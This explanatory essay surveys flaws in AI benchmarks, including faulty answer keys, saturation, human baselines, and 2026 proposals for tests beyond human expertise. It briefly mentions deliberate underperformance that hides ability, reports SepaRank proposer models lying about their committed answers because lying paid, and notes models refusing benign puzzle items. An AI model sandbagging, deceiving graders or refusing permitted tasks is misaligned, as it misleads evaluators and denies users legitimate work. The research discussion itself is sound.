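A judge who can't wait years for outcomes can ask questions with known answers. Most AI benchmarks work this way. Their authors write an answer key, containing the answers they believe are correct, and count how often a system agrees with it. This works well while the authors know more than the system. Once the system knows more, some of its correct answers are marked wrong because the key is wrong.

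### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from experts and accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answers in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. A model that can solve a fifth of the 950 sound questions fails the other 760. It is also marked wrong on the 50 faulty ones, unless it makes the same mistakes as the experts. Those 50 are then about 6% of the questions kept. If the model can solve nine-tenths of the sound questions, only 95 of those are kept, and the 50 faulty ones make up about a third of the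 test. So as models improve, this method produces a worse test unless someone checks the answer key where the models' answers differ from it.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare HLE's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, and then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. HLE's organisers got lower figures from their own audits. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question disputed, so part of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers' may come from how strict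 the auditors were.

A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the worked solution. On questions where the team changed the wording or the answer, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on these questions and overtook Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, although it stayed behind both on the whole exam. The team used AI models to help find and check its corrections, so the revised answer key may slightly favour the answers that models tend to give.

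In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led team of physicists (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took 98 HLE physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and gave each one to a specialist in its subfield. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 86 cases, the marking in four, and the model in only eight.

One of the faults was ambiguity. A question in another benchmark, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Marking errors could be more basic. On the PHYBench benchmark, a program gave GPT-5.6-Sol no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

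GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team dropped the faulty questions. The model averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it, so nearly all of the rise came from removing questions it had failed. The team checked for faults only in questions this model had failed, so they would have missed any question on which the model agreed with a wrong answer key.

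The results on CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of materials, are better evidence because the team checked every question, regardless of how the model had answered. They kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of those. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Outside experts corrected the answer keys in these audits, but Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had to correct their own in *TheoPhysEval*. The test has 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of a kind that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The team had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one problem it failed was to find the equation behind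 a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

The team seems to have found these errors because Astra disagreed with the key. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the answer. Such shared mistakes are a real possibility because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

### How the better system can come second

When a test's answer key contains mistakes, a weaker system can outscore a stronger one. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 questions have wrong keys. A perfect solver matches the key on the other 90 and scores 90. A second system gets only 85 of those 90 right but repeats seven of the authors' ten mistakes, so it scores 92. A longer test with the same error rates wouldn't help, because with 1,000 questions the scores would be 900 and 920.

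A system might repeat the test authors' mistakes because it learned from the same textbooks, or because its training data included the answer key. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, any score above 90% proves that the system gave some of the same wrong answers, but only someone who knows how many answers in the key are wrong can tell.

Rechecking apparent failures helps, but how much depends on which system's failures the authors recheck. They would find all ten wrong keys by rechecking the perfect solver's ten failures, but only three by rechecking the second system's eight. Once they correct those three, the perfect solver scores 93. If the second system answered those three questions correctly, it scores 95 and still comes first.

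The Yale audit's model rankings have the same weakness. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked lowest of three leading models before the corrections and highest after them. But the top two then differed by only 0.3 percentage points on 87 questions, and any wrong answer key that GPT-5.6-Sol had agreed with still counted against the others. The corrections show that the original ranking was unreliable, but not which model is best.

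### Questions that everyone gets right

A test with a flawless answer key can still become useless through saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. HLE was written because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks.

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, shows how much a question loses as it gets easier. It works like the Elo formula, with the question as the system's opponent. If θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

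p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

How much we learn about θ from an answer depends on how fast p changes with θ and how much luck affects the answer. The rate of change is p(1 − p), and the variance of a single answer, scored 0 or 1, is also p(1 − p). The information in the question is the square of the rate of change divided by the variance, which is again p(1 − p).

A question that the system gets right half the time has information 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a question it gets right 99% of the time, the figure is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about 1/25 as much. A test would need about 2,500 of the easy questions to measure a system as precisely as 100 of the harder ones.

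Near the top of a saturated test, much of the difference between systems can come from faulty questions and luck. Suppose a new system is one unit of ability better than an old one. On 100 questions that the old system gets right half the time, the new one gets about 73 right, a gain of 23. On 100 questions that the old system gets right 99% of the time, the new one averages about 99.6, a gain of 0.6. If the answer key is wrong on two questions, a perfect solver would lose two points, more than three times that gain.

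Whether a test is saturated depends on which model takes it. Chandra and colleagues gave the same 50 problems to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, which solved 27, so the test still measures models at that level well. Among the top models, Astra solved 49 with web search and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, but both solved 46 without it. Each model attempted the full set only once under each condition, so a gap of three problems is weak evidence that Astra is better.

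METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the same difficulty with a different kind of scale. It records how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to task length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Only 14 of the original 170 tasks took people at least eight hours. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated".

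To set upper and lower limits on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its time horizon. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

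When a model does well even on the longest tasks, METR's estimate of its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how METR extends the success curve beyond those tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, they reach 1 to 1 after two doublings, so the horizon is 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, the horizon is 32 hours. Data from tasks of up to 16 hours may not be enough to decide between the two.

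METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in how METR fitted the curve lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The leading models have improved a lot since Opus 4.6, so their upper limits on the same tasks would presumably be even harder to find.

### A floor without a ceiling

Longer tasks would restore METR's upper limit, at least for a while, but the judge must also be able to mark the answers. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) uses this requirement to show that every test has a limit, because a judge can't give different verdicts on things it can't tell apart. Let P(s) be what the judge perceives when presented with s. The verdict can depend only on P(s), so f(s) = g(P(s)) for some function g. If s and s′ look the same to the judge, then P(s) = P(s′), and so f(s) = f(s′).

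Suppose a judge tests people's colour vision by holding up a paint sample and asking for another of the same colour. Someone who can't tell red from green has to respond to a red sample and a green one in the same way, so the judge sees a mistake on at least one of them. Someone who sees colours exactly as the judge does can pass, and so can a decorator who distinguishes ten shades where the judge sees only one, because the judge will accept any of the ten. A pass therefore shows that a person can draw at least the judge's distinctions, but not whether they can draw finer ones.

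Mahran calls this kind of test an "echo test" and proves that no test the judge can grade reveals more about which distinctions someone can draw. Asking harder questions doesn't raise the floor if the judge can't tell better answers from worse ones. A judge with sharper perception would raise it, and so would a second judge who notices differences the first misses. The judge gets no warning that either is needed, because a pass looks the same whether the test was fine enough or far too coarse.

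The lemma also explains some of the wrong answer keys. Whoever wrote the CritPt question apparently didn't notice that it was two different questions under the two conventions, so any single answer would be wrong for one of them.

Failing a test can show that a task is beyond a system only if the system was trying. If the system deliberately underperforms, the test leaves its upper limit unknown, just as it does when the judge can't see fine differences.

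These results assume that the system's reply depends only on what it perceives of the current question, so it can't remember earlier ones. Mahran counts any random choice the system makes as part of the question. To be sure of catching a weakness, the judge must try every case, or at least both cases that the system confuses, but real tests only sample the possible cases. The proofs also treat the ability to tell two cases apart as all or nothing.

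This last assumption does not cover many ordinary judgements. For example, a judge who prefers the better system's answer only 60% of the time still perceives some difference, and the lemma rules out only judgements where the judge perceives none. The lemma also allows us to count a judge's tools as part of the judge. An accountant with a pocket calculator can spot multiplication errors that they would miss without it.

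A system can also tell things apart without being able to do anything useful with them. A photocopier would pass a written echo test, because it can return any page it receives. Mahran accepts this, and claims only that a system can't do a task correctly if the task depends on a distinction the system doesn't make. So the echo test gives a lower bound on what a system can distinguish, and a test of skill has to require more than copying.

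### Which humans are "human level"?

Test scores mean little to most people without a comparison, and the usual comparison is with humans. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort they were allowed. Suppose graduate students average 70% on a test and adults worldwide would average 30%. The same score of 50% would put a system below human level by the first standard and above it by the second.

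Researchers often compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, mention graduate students, collaborators and paid online workers. They also note that samples tend to come from rich, educated, Western countries. They prefer METR's approach of measuring tasks by how long people take to do them, but note that its sample of people is also very specific.

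They propose to measure every question against the population of the whole world. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base that sets the size of each step. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Suppose half of a sample of university students get a question right, but only 5% of the world's adults would. The students' results put it at level 0.3 and the world's at level 1.3, a whole level higher.

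Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how the world's population would do. They draw on public results from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, along with several other collections. For each question, they give the model the sample's success rate and a description of who took the test. The model's estimate accounts for factors such as age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. They use these estimates to set the base B separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

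To check the method, the team had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. With the best instructions, the errors were small and the model mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. This is encouraging, but everyone in both groups had taken the tests. Extrapolating from the sample to the whole world is a much bigger step, and there are no results to check it against. The model's estimates are probably least reliable for people who rarely appear in its training data, who are also the people missing from the samples.

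Even a perfect estimate would not extend the scale far above human ability. The scales start at 0 and end in an open category, "5 or more". With B = 10, only one person in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question, and all harder questions go into the same category. Adding levels would help only up to about 9.9, the level of a question that exactly one of the world's eight billion people can answer. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so two such questions can't have different levels even if one is far harder for an AI system than the other.

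## Can tests be built that outlast their authors' abilities?

A scale based on how many people can answer a question cannot rank questions that nobody can answer. A test that goes further has to get its questions, its marking or its measure of difficulty from something other than human experts. Researchers proposed three such tests in 2026. Each uses language models for work that people used to do, so the models' limits can affect the results instead of human limits. An older, more modest method makes the three tests easier to assess because it finds mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer.

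### Catching contradictions

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about the teams can see that this is wrong, because no team wins the cup without surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. Each check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q that the true answers must then satisfy:

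If P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold.

Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x. If Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which one.

The team tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating the position doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chances at 0%. A beginner can see that one of these ratings must be badly wrong. Searching eight times as many positions made such failures only about three to seven times rarer.

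The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves much more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but for about 11% of the question pairs they missed by more than 20 percentage points. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it when the only change was a worse criminal record.

Passing the checks proves very little. A forecaster that says 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about opposites or reworded questions, and satisfies Bayes' rule, but its forecasts are useless. A developer can also fix one kind of contradiction without fixing others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of large failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions.

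The observer in this method is whoever supplies the rules, and can be much weaker than the system. The beginner is much weaker at chess, for example, but has to know that rotating the board makes no difference. In a field that nobody understands well, people may know few such rules. The checks also produce a list of mistakes, whereas most people who test AI models want to know which model is better.

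### An answer stands until someone finds a mistake

A test can have a rival model look for a mistake in a particular answer instead of relying on general rules. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. It counts an answer as correct unless a critic points out a specific error that a judge can check.

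Suppose a 50-page proof assumes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A judge who cannot follow the proof can still find the error if a critic suggests trying n = 40. The result is 1,681, which the judge can confirm with a pocket calculator is 41 × 41, so the proof fails.

In this test, one model writes a question and its own answer. Another model may object that the question is ambiguous or that the author's answer is wrong, and if the judges agree, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise the second model gives its own answer. The author either accepts it or names an error, in which case the two models can argue for up to five turns each. A panel of the remaining models then votes on the objection, and if they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

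The researchers turn the results into ratings with this formula:

Probability that the answer stands = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

β is the strength of the answering model, α is the usual difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than usual for that author. This is the Rasch model with a question's difficulty split into α and δ. For example, if β is 2 and α is 1, an answer to a typical question stands 73% of the time. If the question is 1.5 units harder than usual, the figure drops to 38%. The researchers estimate all three numbers from who won, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between the numbers matter.

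Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in all, and tried to answer the other models' questions. After the team dropped the faulty questions, 1,897 results remained, and the answer stood in about 65% of them. Ratings based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answer would stand.

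The ratings also agreed fairly well with three mathematics contests, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means the same order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four strongest models scored above 80% on every contest and the other four scored below 30%. A test that separated these two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would still have an average correlation of 0.76.

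The team tested whether weak models are good enough judges by having each model rule on the claims that people had decided. GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering questions, agreed with the human rulings 93% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2. This supports the idea that checking a named error is much easier than solving the problem. But people had ruled on only 61 claims, so the gap between the two models is just two claims. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates, could use AI tools, and could skip questions outside their field, so the comparison covers only claims that people could still follow.

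Replacing the human judges with weak models hardly changed the ranking, but people had decided so few of the results that this was to be expected.

Marro and colleagues say that "correct" here is relative to the critics, the judge and the effort they can spend. In 1,201 cases the question's author accepted the answer, and the rules required no further review. So if the author and the answering model made the same mistake, the wrong answer stood. Goel and colleagues found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that this could become more common.

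A correct answer can also fail if it leaves out steps that the judges need, because the author can object that nobody can check it and the judges may agree. A model that needs few steps to establish that something is true, and so writes few down, would then score lower than one that spells everything out. This is reasonable if the aim is to find models whose work people can use, but it makes the score depend directly on the judges' limits.

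Who writes the questions matters even more than who judges the answers. The four stronger models won every time on questions written by the four weaker ones. Either those questions were too easy or the weaker models missed mistakes in the answers, so their questions couldn't show which of the strong models was best. Only questions from other strong models did that. If one system were far ahead of all the others, then, none of them could write a useful question for it.

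The method also requires mistakes that a critic can demonstrate briefly. Many mistakes in mathematics and programming can be shown with a counterexample or a failed test case. A dull poem or an unwise policy usually has no single line that proves it bad.

### Difficulty measured on a small model

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking can rate a question's difficulty only after models have tried to answer it. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to measure difficulty beforehand, so that a weak model can set problems for a much stronger one. His test, C-test ONE, is a successor to the letter-sequence C-test he developed with Neus Minaya-Collado in the 1990s.

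In the original C-test, a program in a very simple computer language generated each sequence, and the length of the shortest such program measured its difficulty. An item also had to be "unquestionable", meaning that no other rule of similar length continued the sequence differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because the next letter is c if each letter appears once more than the one before, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

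Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, but a short program may take far too long to run. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts time as well:

Kt(x) = min{ |p| + log₂ t(p) }

The minimum is over all programs p that produce x, |p| is a program's length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 bits, while a 24-bit program that takes 8 steps gives 24 + 3 = 27. The length and the logarithm of the time are added because someone could find the program by trying all possible programs and giving the shorter ones more time. That search takes at most about 2^|p| × t(p) steps, the logarithm of which is |p| + log₂ t(p). Each extra bit of difficulty therefore doubles the work of such a search.

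C-test ONE replaces the simple computer with a small language model, and the program with a hint in ordinary words. The length of the hint is the model's prediction loss on it after seeing the start of the sequence, so a hint that the model half expects costs little. The difficulty of the item is the lowest value of

log₂(1 / P(hint, given the terms shown)) + log₂(number of tokens the model uses)

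among the hints with which the model continues the sequence correctly. Because the model knows the names of the months and the kings of England, items can use this knowledge too.

One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote the items, took the months in order, reversed each name, kept the first three letters and added a number. The next term is enu6, from June. Gemini also wrote rival rules, such as one that kept the whole reversed name for short months, and the procedure automatically added simpler rivals, such as starting again with yra6. Under the main reference model, Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters), the shortest description of the whole sequence was 128.3 bits, and every rival had to be at least 20.6 bits longer. All of them were, so five terms made the item unquestionable. With a much wider margin no item would pass, because every sequence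 has a rival of the form "the same rule, except for the next term".

The item then needed certification, meaning that the reference model had to be able to continue the sequence with some help. Qwen3-14B received the five terms and had to give the next 20. It failed without a hint, and with the hint "nth month" it got only four terms right. With "Month names reversed" it got all 20. That hint contributed 39.5 bits and the 1,792 tokens the model used contributed 10.8, giving the item a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

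A weak model can certify problems that stronger models can't solve, because it receives hints and they don't. In one item, each term of a sequence names a snooker ball and gives a number calculated through several steps of arithmetic. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence only after reading the complete rule, which gave the item a difficulty of 302.9 bits. All 36 attempts at this item by the twelve models tested failed.

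Gemini wrote 151 items, of which Qwen3-14B certified 51. The smaller Qwen3-8B certified only 32. On the 51 items, the test-takers tended to succeed less often as difficulty in bits increased, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this was 143 bits.

The formula may matter less than this suggests. Counting the characters in the simplest description of each whole sequence gives a correlation of −0.70. Leaving running time out of the formula gives −0.78, so Levin's addition of it made almost no difference here, although it might in longer tasks.

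The certified items go up to 380 bits, but only 10 of them are above 190. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest test-taker, succeeded in 27% of its attempts at these ten. On seven of them, none of the six strongest models succeeded most of the time. Anthropic's models refused to answer some items, so not every failure shows a lack of ability. Hernández-Orallo suspects their safety filters mistook the strange sequences for attempts to get round the rules. He let substitute models answer many of the refused items and counted the remaining refusals as failures. Leaving those refusals out doesn't change the correlation of −0.79.

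### The same sequence on different models

Items generally get higher difficulty scores when the reference model is weaker. The months item's difficulty is 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B but 113.5 with Qwen3-8B, because the smaller model couldn't use the three-word hint and needed the whole rule. Across the test, abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times as large as those measured with Qwen3-14B, much like temperatures on two scales that share a zero but have degrees of different sizes.

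Single items can differ in less regular ways. One measures 97 bits on Qwen3-14B and only 12 on Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model of similar size. But the three reference models rank the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen reference machine can make the best agent look like the worst, which left open how much sensible machines would disagree. All three models here are language models that learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about machines built in some other way.

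The reference model also has an advantage on its own test, because it can certify only items that it can continue with help. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning certified, each model's own measure of difficulty predicted its successes better than the other model's measure did. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the reference models out of the main results.

Gemini is also an observer in this test, because an item can pass as unquestionable if Gemini misses a simple rival. One item combines Michelin stars, tastes and days of the week, taking a term from each list in turn and starting with "1 star, sweet, monday". The terms shown include four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter) and stop just before the fifth, which is officially "umami". Someone who learned at school that there are four basic tastes would say "sweet", as several of the test-takers did. Qwen3-14B also answered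 "sweet" until it received a hint that there were five. Gemini had proposed the four-taste rule, but its version was over 165 bits long and the limit was about 152, so the item passed. A shorter wording of the rule might have kept the item from passing.

A difficulty measured in bits is also only an upper limit, since someone may find a hint that takes fewer bits. For the months item, "Months reversed" takes slightly fewer bits and would probably have worked, but the procedure never tested it.

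Another doubt is whether the hardest items measure the intended ability. Seeing 60 terms of the snooker sequence shortened the description of its rule by only about 12 bits, out of roughly 300, because the terms contain so little information about how they were generated. The output of a cipher with a secret key would be an extreme case, since no test-taker could continue it without the key, which would make the task easy. A test full of such items would be very hard, but it would mostly measure the ability to break codes.

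### Questions that split the other models

When models set questions for each other, they can use the same trick. One could multiply two enormous primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 1 or 3, knowing that nobody else could find out. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, designed a game in which such questions should earn nothing. They also wanted to avoid judges, because they think a judge would have to be at least as capable as the models. (GPT-3.5's rulings on other models' mathematics suggest that this isn't always true.)

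In their game, SepaRank, one model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Other models, the solvers, each state the probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer earns more the more they disagree:

Proposer's reward = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Solver's loss = (pᵢ − a)²

Here pᵢ is one solver's probability, p̄ is the average of the solvers' probabilities, and a is 1 if the proposer committed to yes and 0 if it committed to no.

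One question was whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does in French Guiana. Suppose the proposer commits to yes, three solvers say 90% and two say 10%. The proposer earns about 0.15, the three lose 0.01 each, and the two lose 0.81 each. On the question about the primes, sensible solvers would all say 50%, so the proposer would earn nothing.

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models, which took turns as proposer and faced five solvers each time. A model's total score weights its results as proposer and as solver equally, both measured relative to the other models. In one version of the game the proposers wrote questions in English, and in another they wrote short programs whose output the solvers had to predict. GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-4o mini last in both. The total scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average results on existing benchmarks.

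This is a good result for a game without an answer key or a judge, but it comes from a small experiment with wide margins of error. To save money, the team also ran the models with as little reasoning as possible. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, then improved when the team let them reason.

A more serious problem is that proposers gain by lying. The team could run the programs to see which proposers had committed to the wrong output. About 87% of the commitments were right, but the wrong ones earned 2.4 times as much on average. This may be because some solvers worked out what the program would do while others expected a trick, so their probabilities were far apart. GPT-5.5, the overall winner, was also the least honest proposer.

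As a result, solvers have to predict the proposer as well as the answer. In a further trial, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to the answer "no". A solver who was 99% sure of "yes" would lose 0.98 on that question, while one who said 50% would lose only 0.25. One solver noticed this proposer's habits and started answering 50% to be safe. Han and colleagues reasonably regard understanding other players as part of intelligence, but a high total doesn't show whether it came from greater knowledge, better reasoning or skill at bluffing.

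SepaRank may also be unable to show how far ahead the best model is. If one model could solve a problem that baffled the other ten, that model would gain nothing by asking about it, because the others would all answer 50%. It could show its lead only by answering questions written by weaker models. The team suggests choosing strong models as solvers more often, so that proposers have a reason to write questions that separate them. This should help if several models are close at the top, but not if one is far ahead.

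### What replaces the human examiner

The three tests give the examiner's work to different observers, and so they fail in different ways.

| Test | Who sets the items | Who checks the answers | What the score is relative to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | The competing models | The question's author, then a panel of models, then people | The other models, the critics and the judges | Models share a mistake, or no author is strong enough |
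| C-test ONE | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini, after a small reference model has certified the items | The reference model's language and knowledge | Gemini misses a simpler rule, or an item is only obscure |
| SepaRank | The competing models | Nobody, since the proposer's committed answer counts | The other models in the game | Lying pays, or one model is far ahead |

C-test ONE is the only one of the three tests whose scores don't depend on which other models take part. Its reference model can stay the same for years, so someone could compare a model from 2026 with one from 2030. The other two tests would allow that comparison only if some of the old models kept taking part.

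### Can old benchmarks validate a new test?

All three teams compared their results with existing benchmarks. C-test ONE used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the ten test-takers in the index, the rank correlation was 0.76.

Agreement of this kind can rule out some bad tests. If a game ranked GPT-4o mini above GPT-5.5, it would probably be measuring something other than general ability. But these tests are supposed to work where the old benchmarks don't, and agreement where both work is only indirect evidence that they do. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so someone building a thermometer for lower temperatures might compare it with a mercury one at room temperature. A disagreement would be cause for concern, but even if the two agreed, the new thermometer could still be wrong at −100 °C.

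Saturated benchmarks can't be used to check how a new test ranks the strongest models. Suppose the three best models all get full marks on every old benchmark. Two new tests could then rank those three in opposite orders and still have the same correlation with the old results. The correlation depends entirely on the weaker models, which the old benchmarks could already measure.

Disagreement between tests is just as hard to interpret. If a new test ranks the leading models differently, it may measure a difference that the old benchmarks missed, or it may be faulty. Choosing new tests for the highest correlation with old benchmarks would favour tests that repeat the old ones, including their mistakes.

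A better approach is to build the test with weak models, use it on strong ones, and have people check the results while they still can. C-test ONE comes closest to this. Qwen3-14B is far weaker than GPT-5.6-Sol, but its measure of difficulty predicted fairly well which items the stronger models would fail. Gemini wrote the items and many of the rivals, though, so this doesn't show that a weak model could have built the test alone. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking does worse by this standard. Weak models did well as judges, but as authors they couldn't separate the strong models at all.

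The part of the scale above today's abilities has to be checked differently, by waiting for better models. If C-test ONE's bits measure difficulty well, later models should mostly solve the unsolved items near 200 bits before those near 300. If they solve them in no particular order, the scale doesn't work in the range Hernández-Orallo designed it for. He has published the items, so later models may see the answers in training. A fair trial would therefore need new items, with their difficulties recorded before anyone tests the models.
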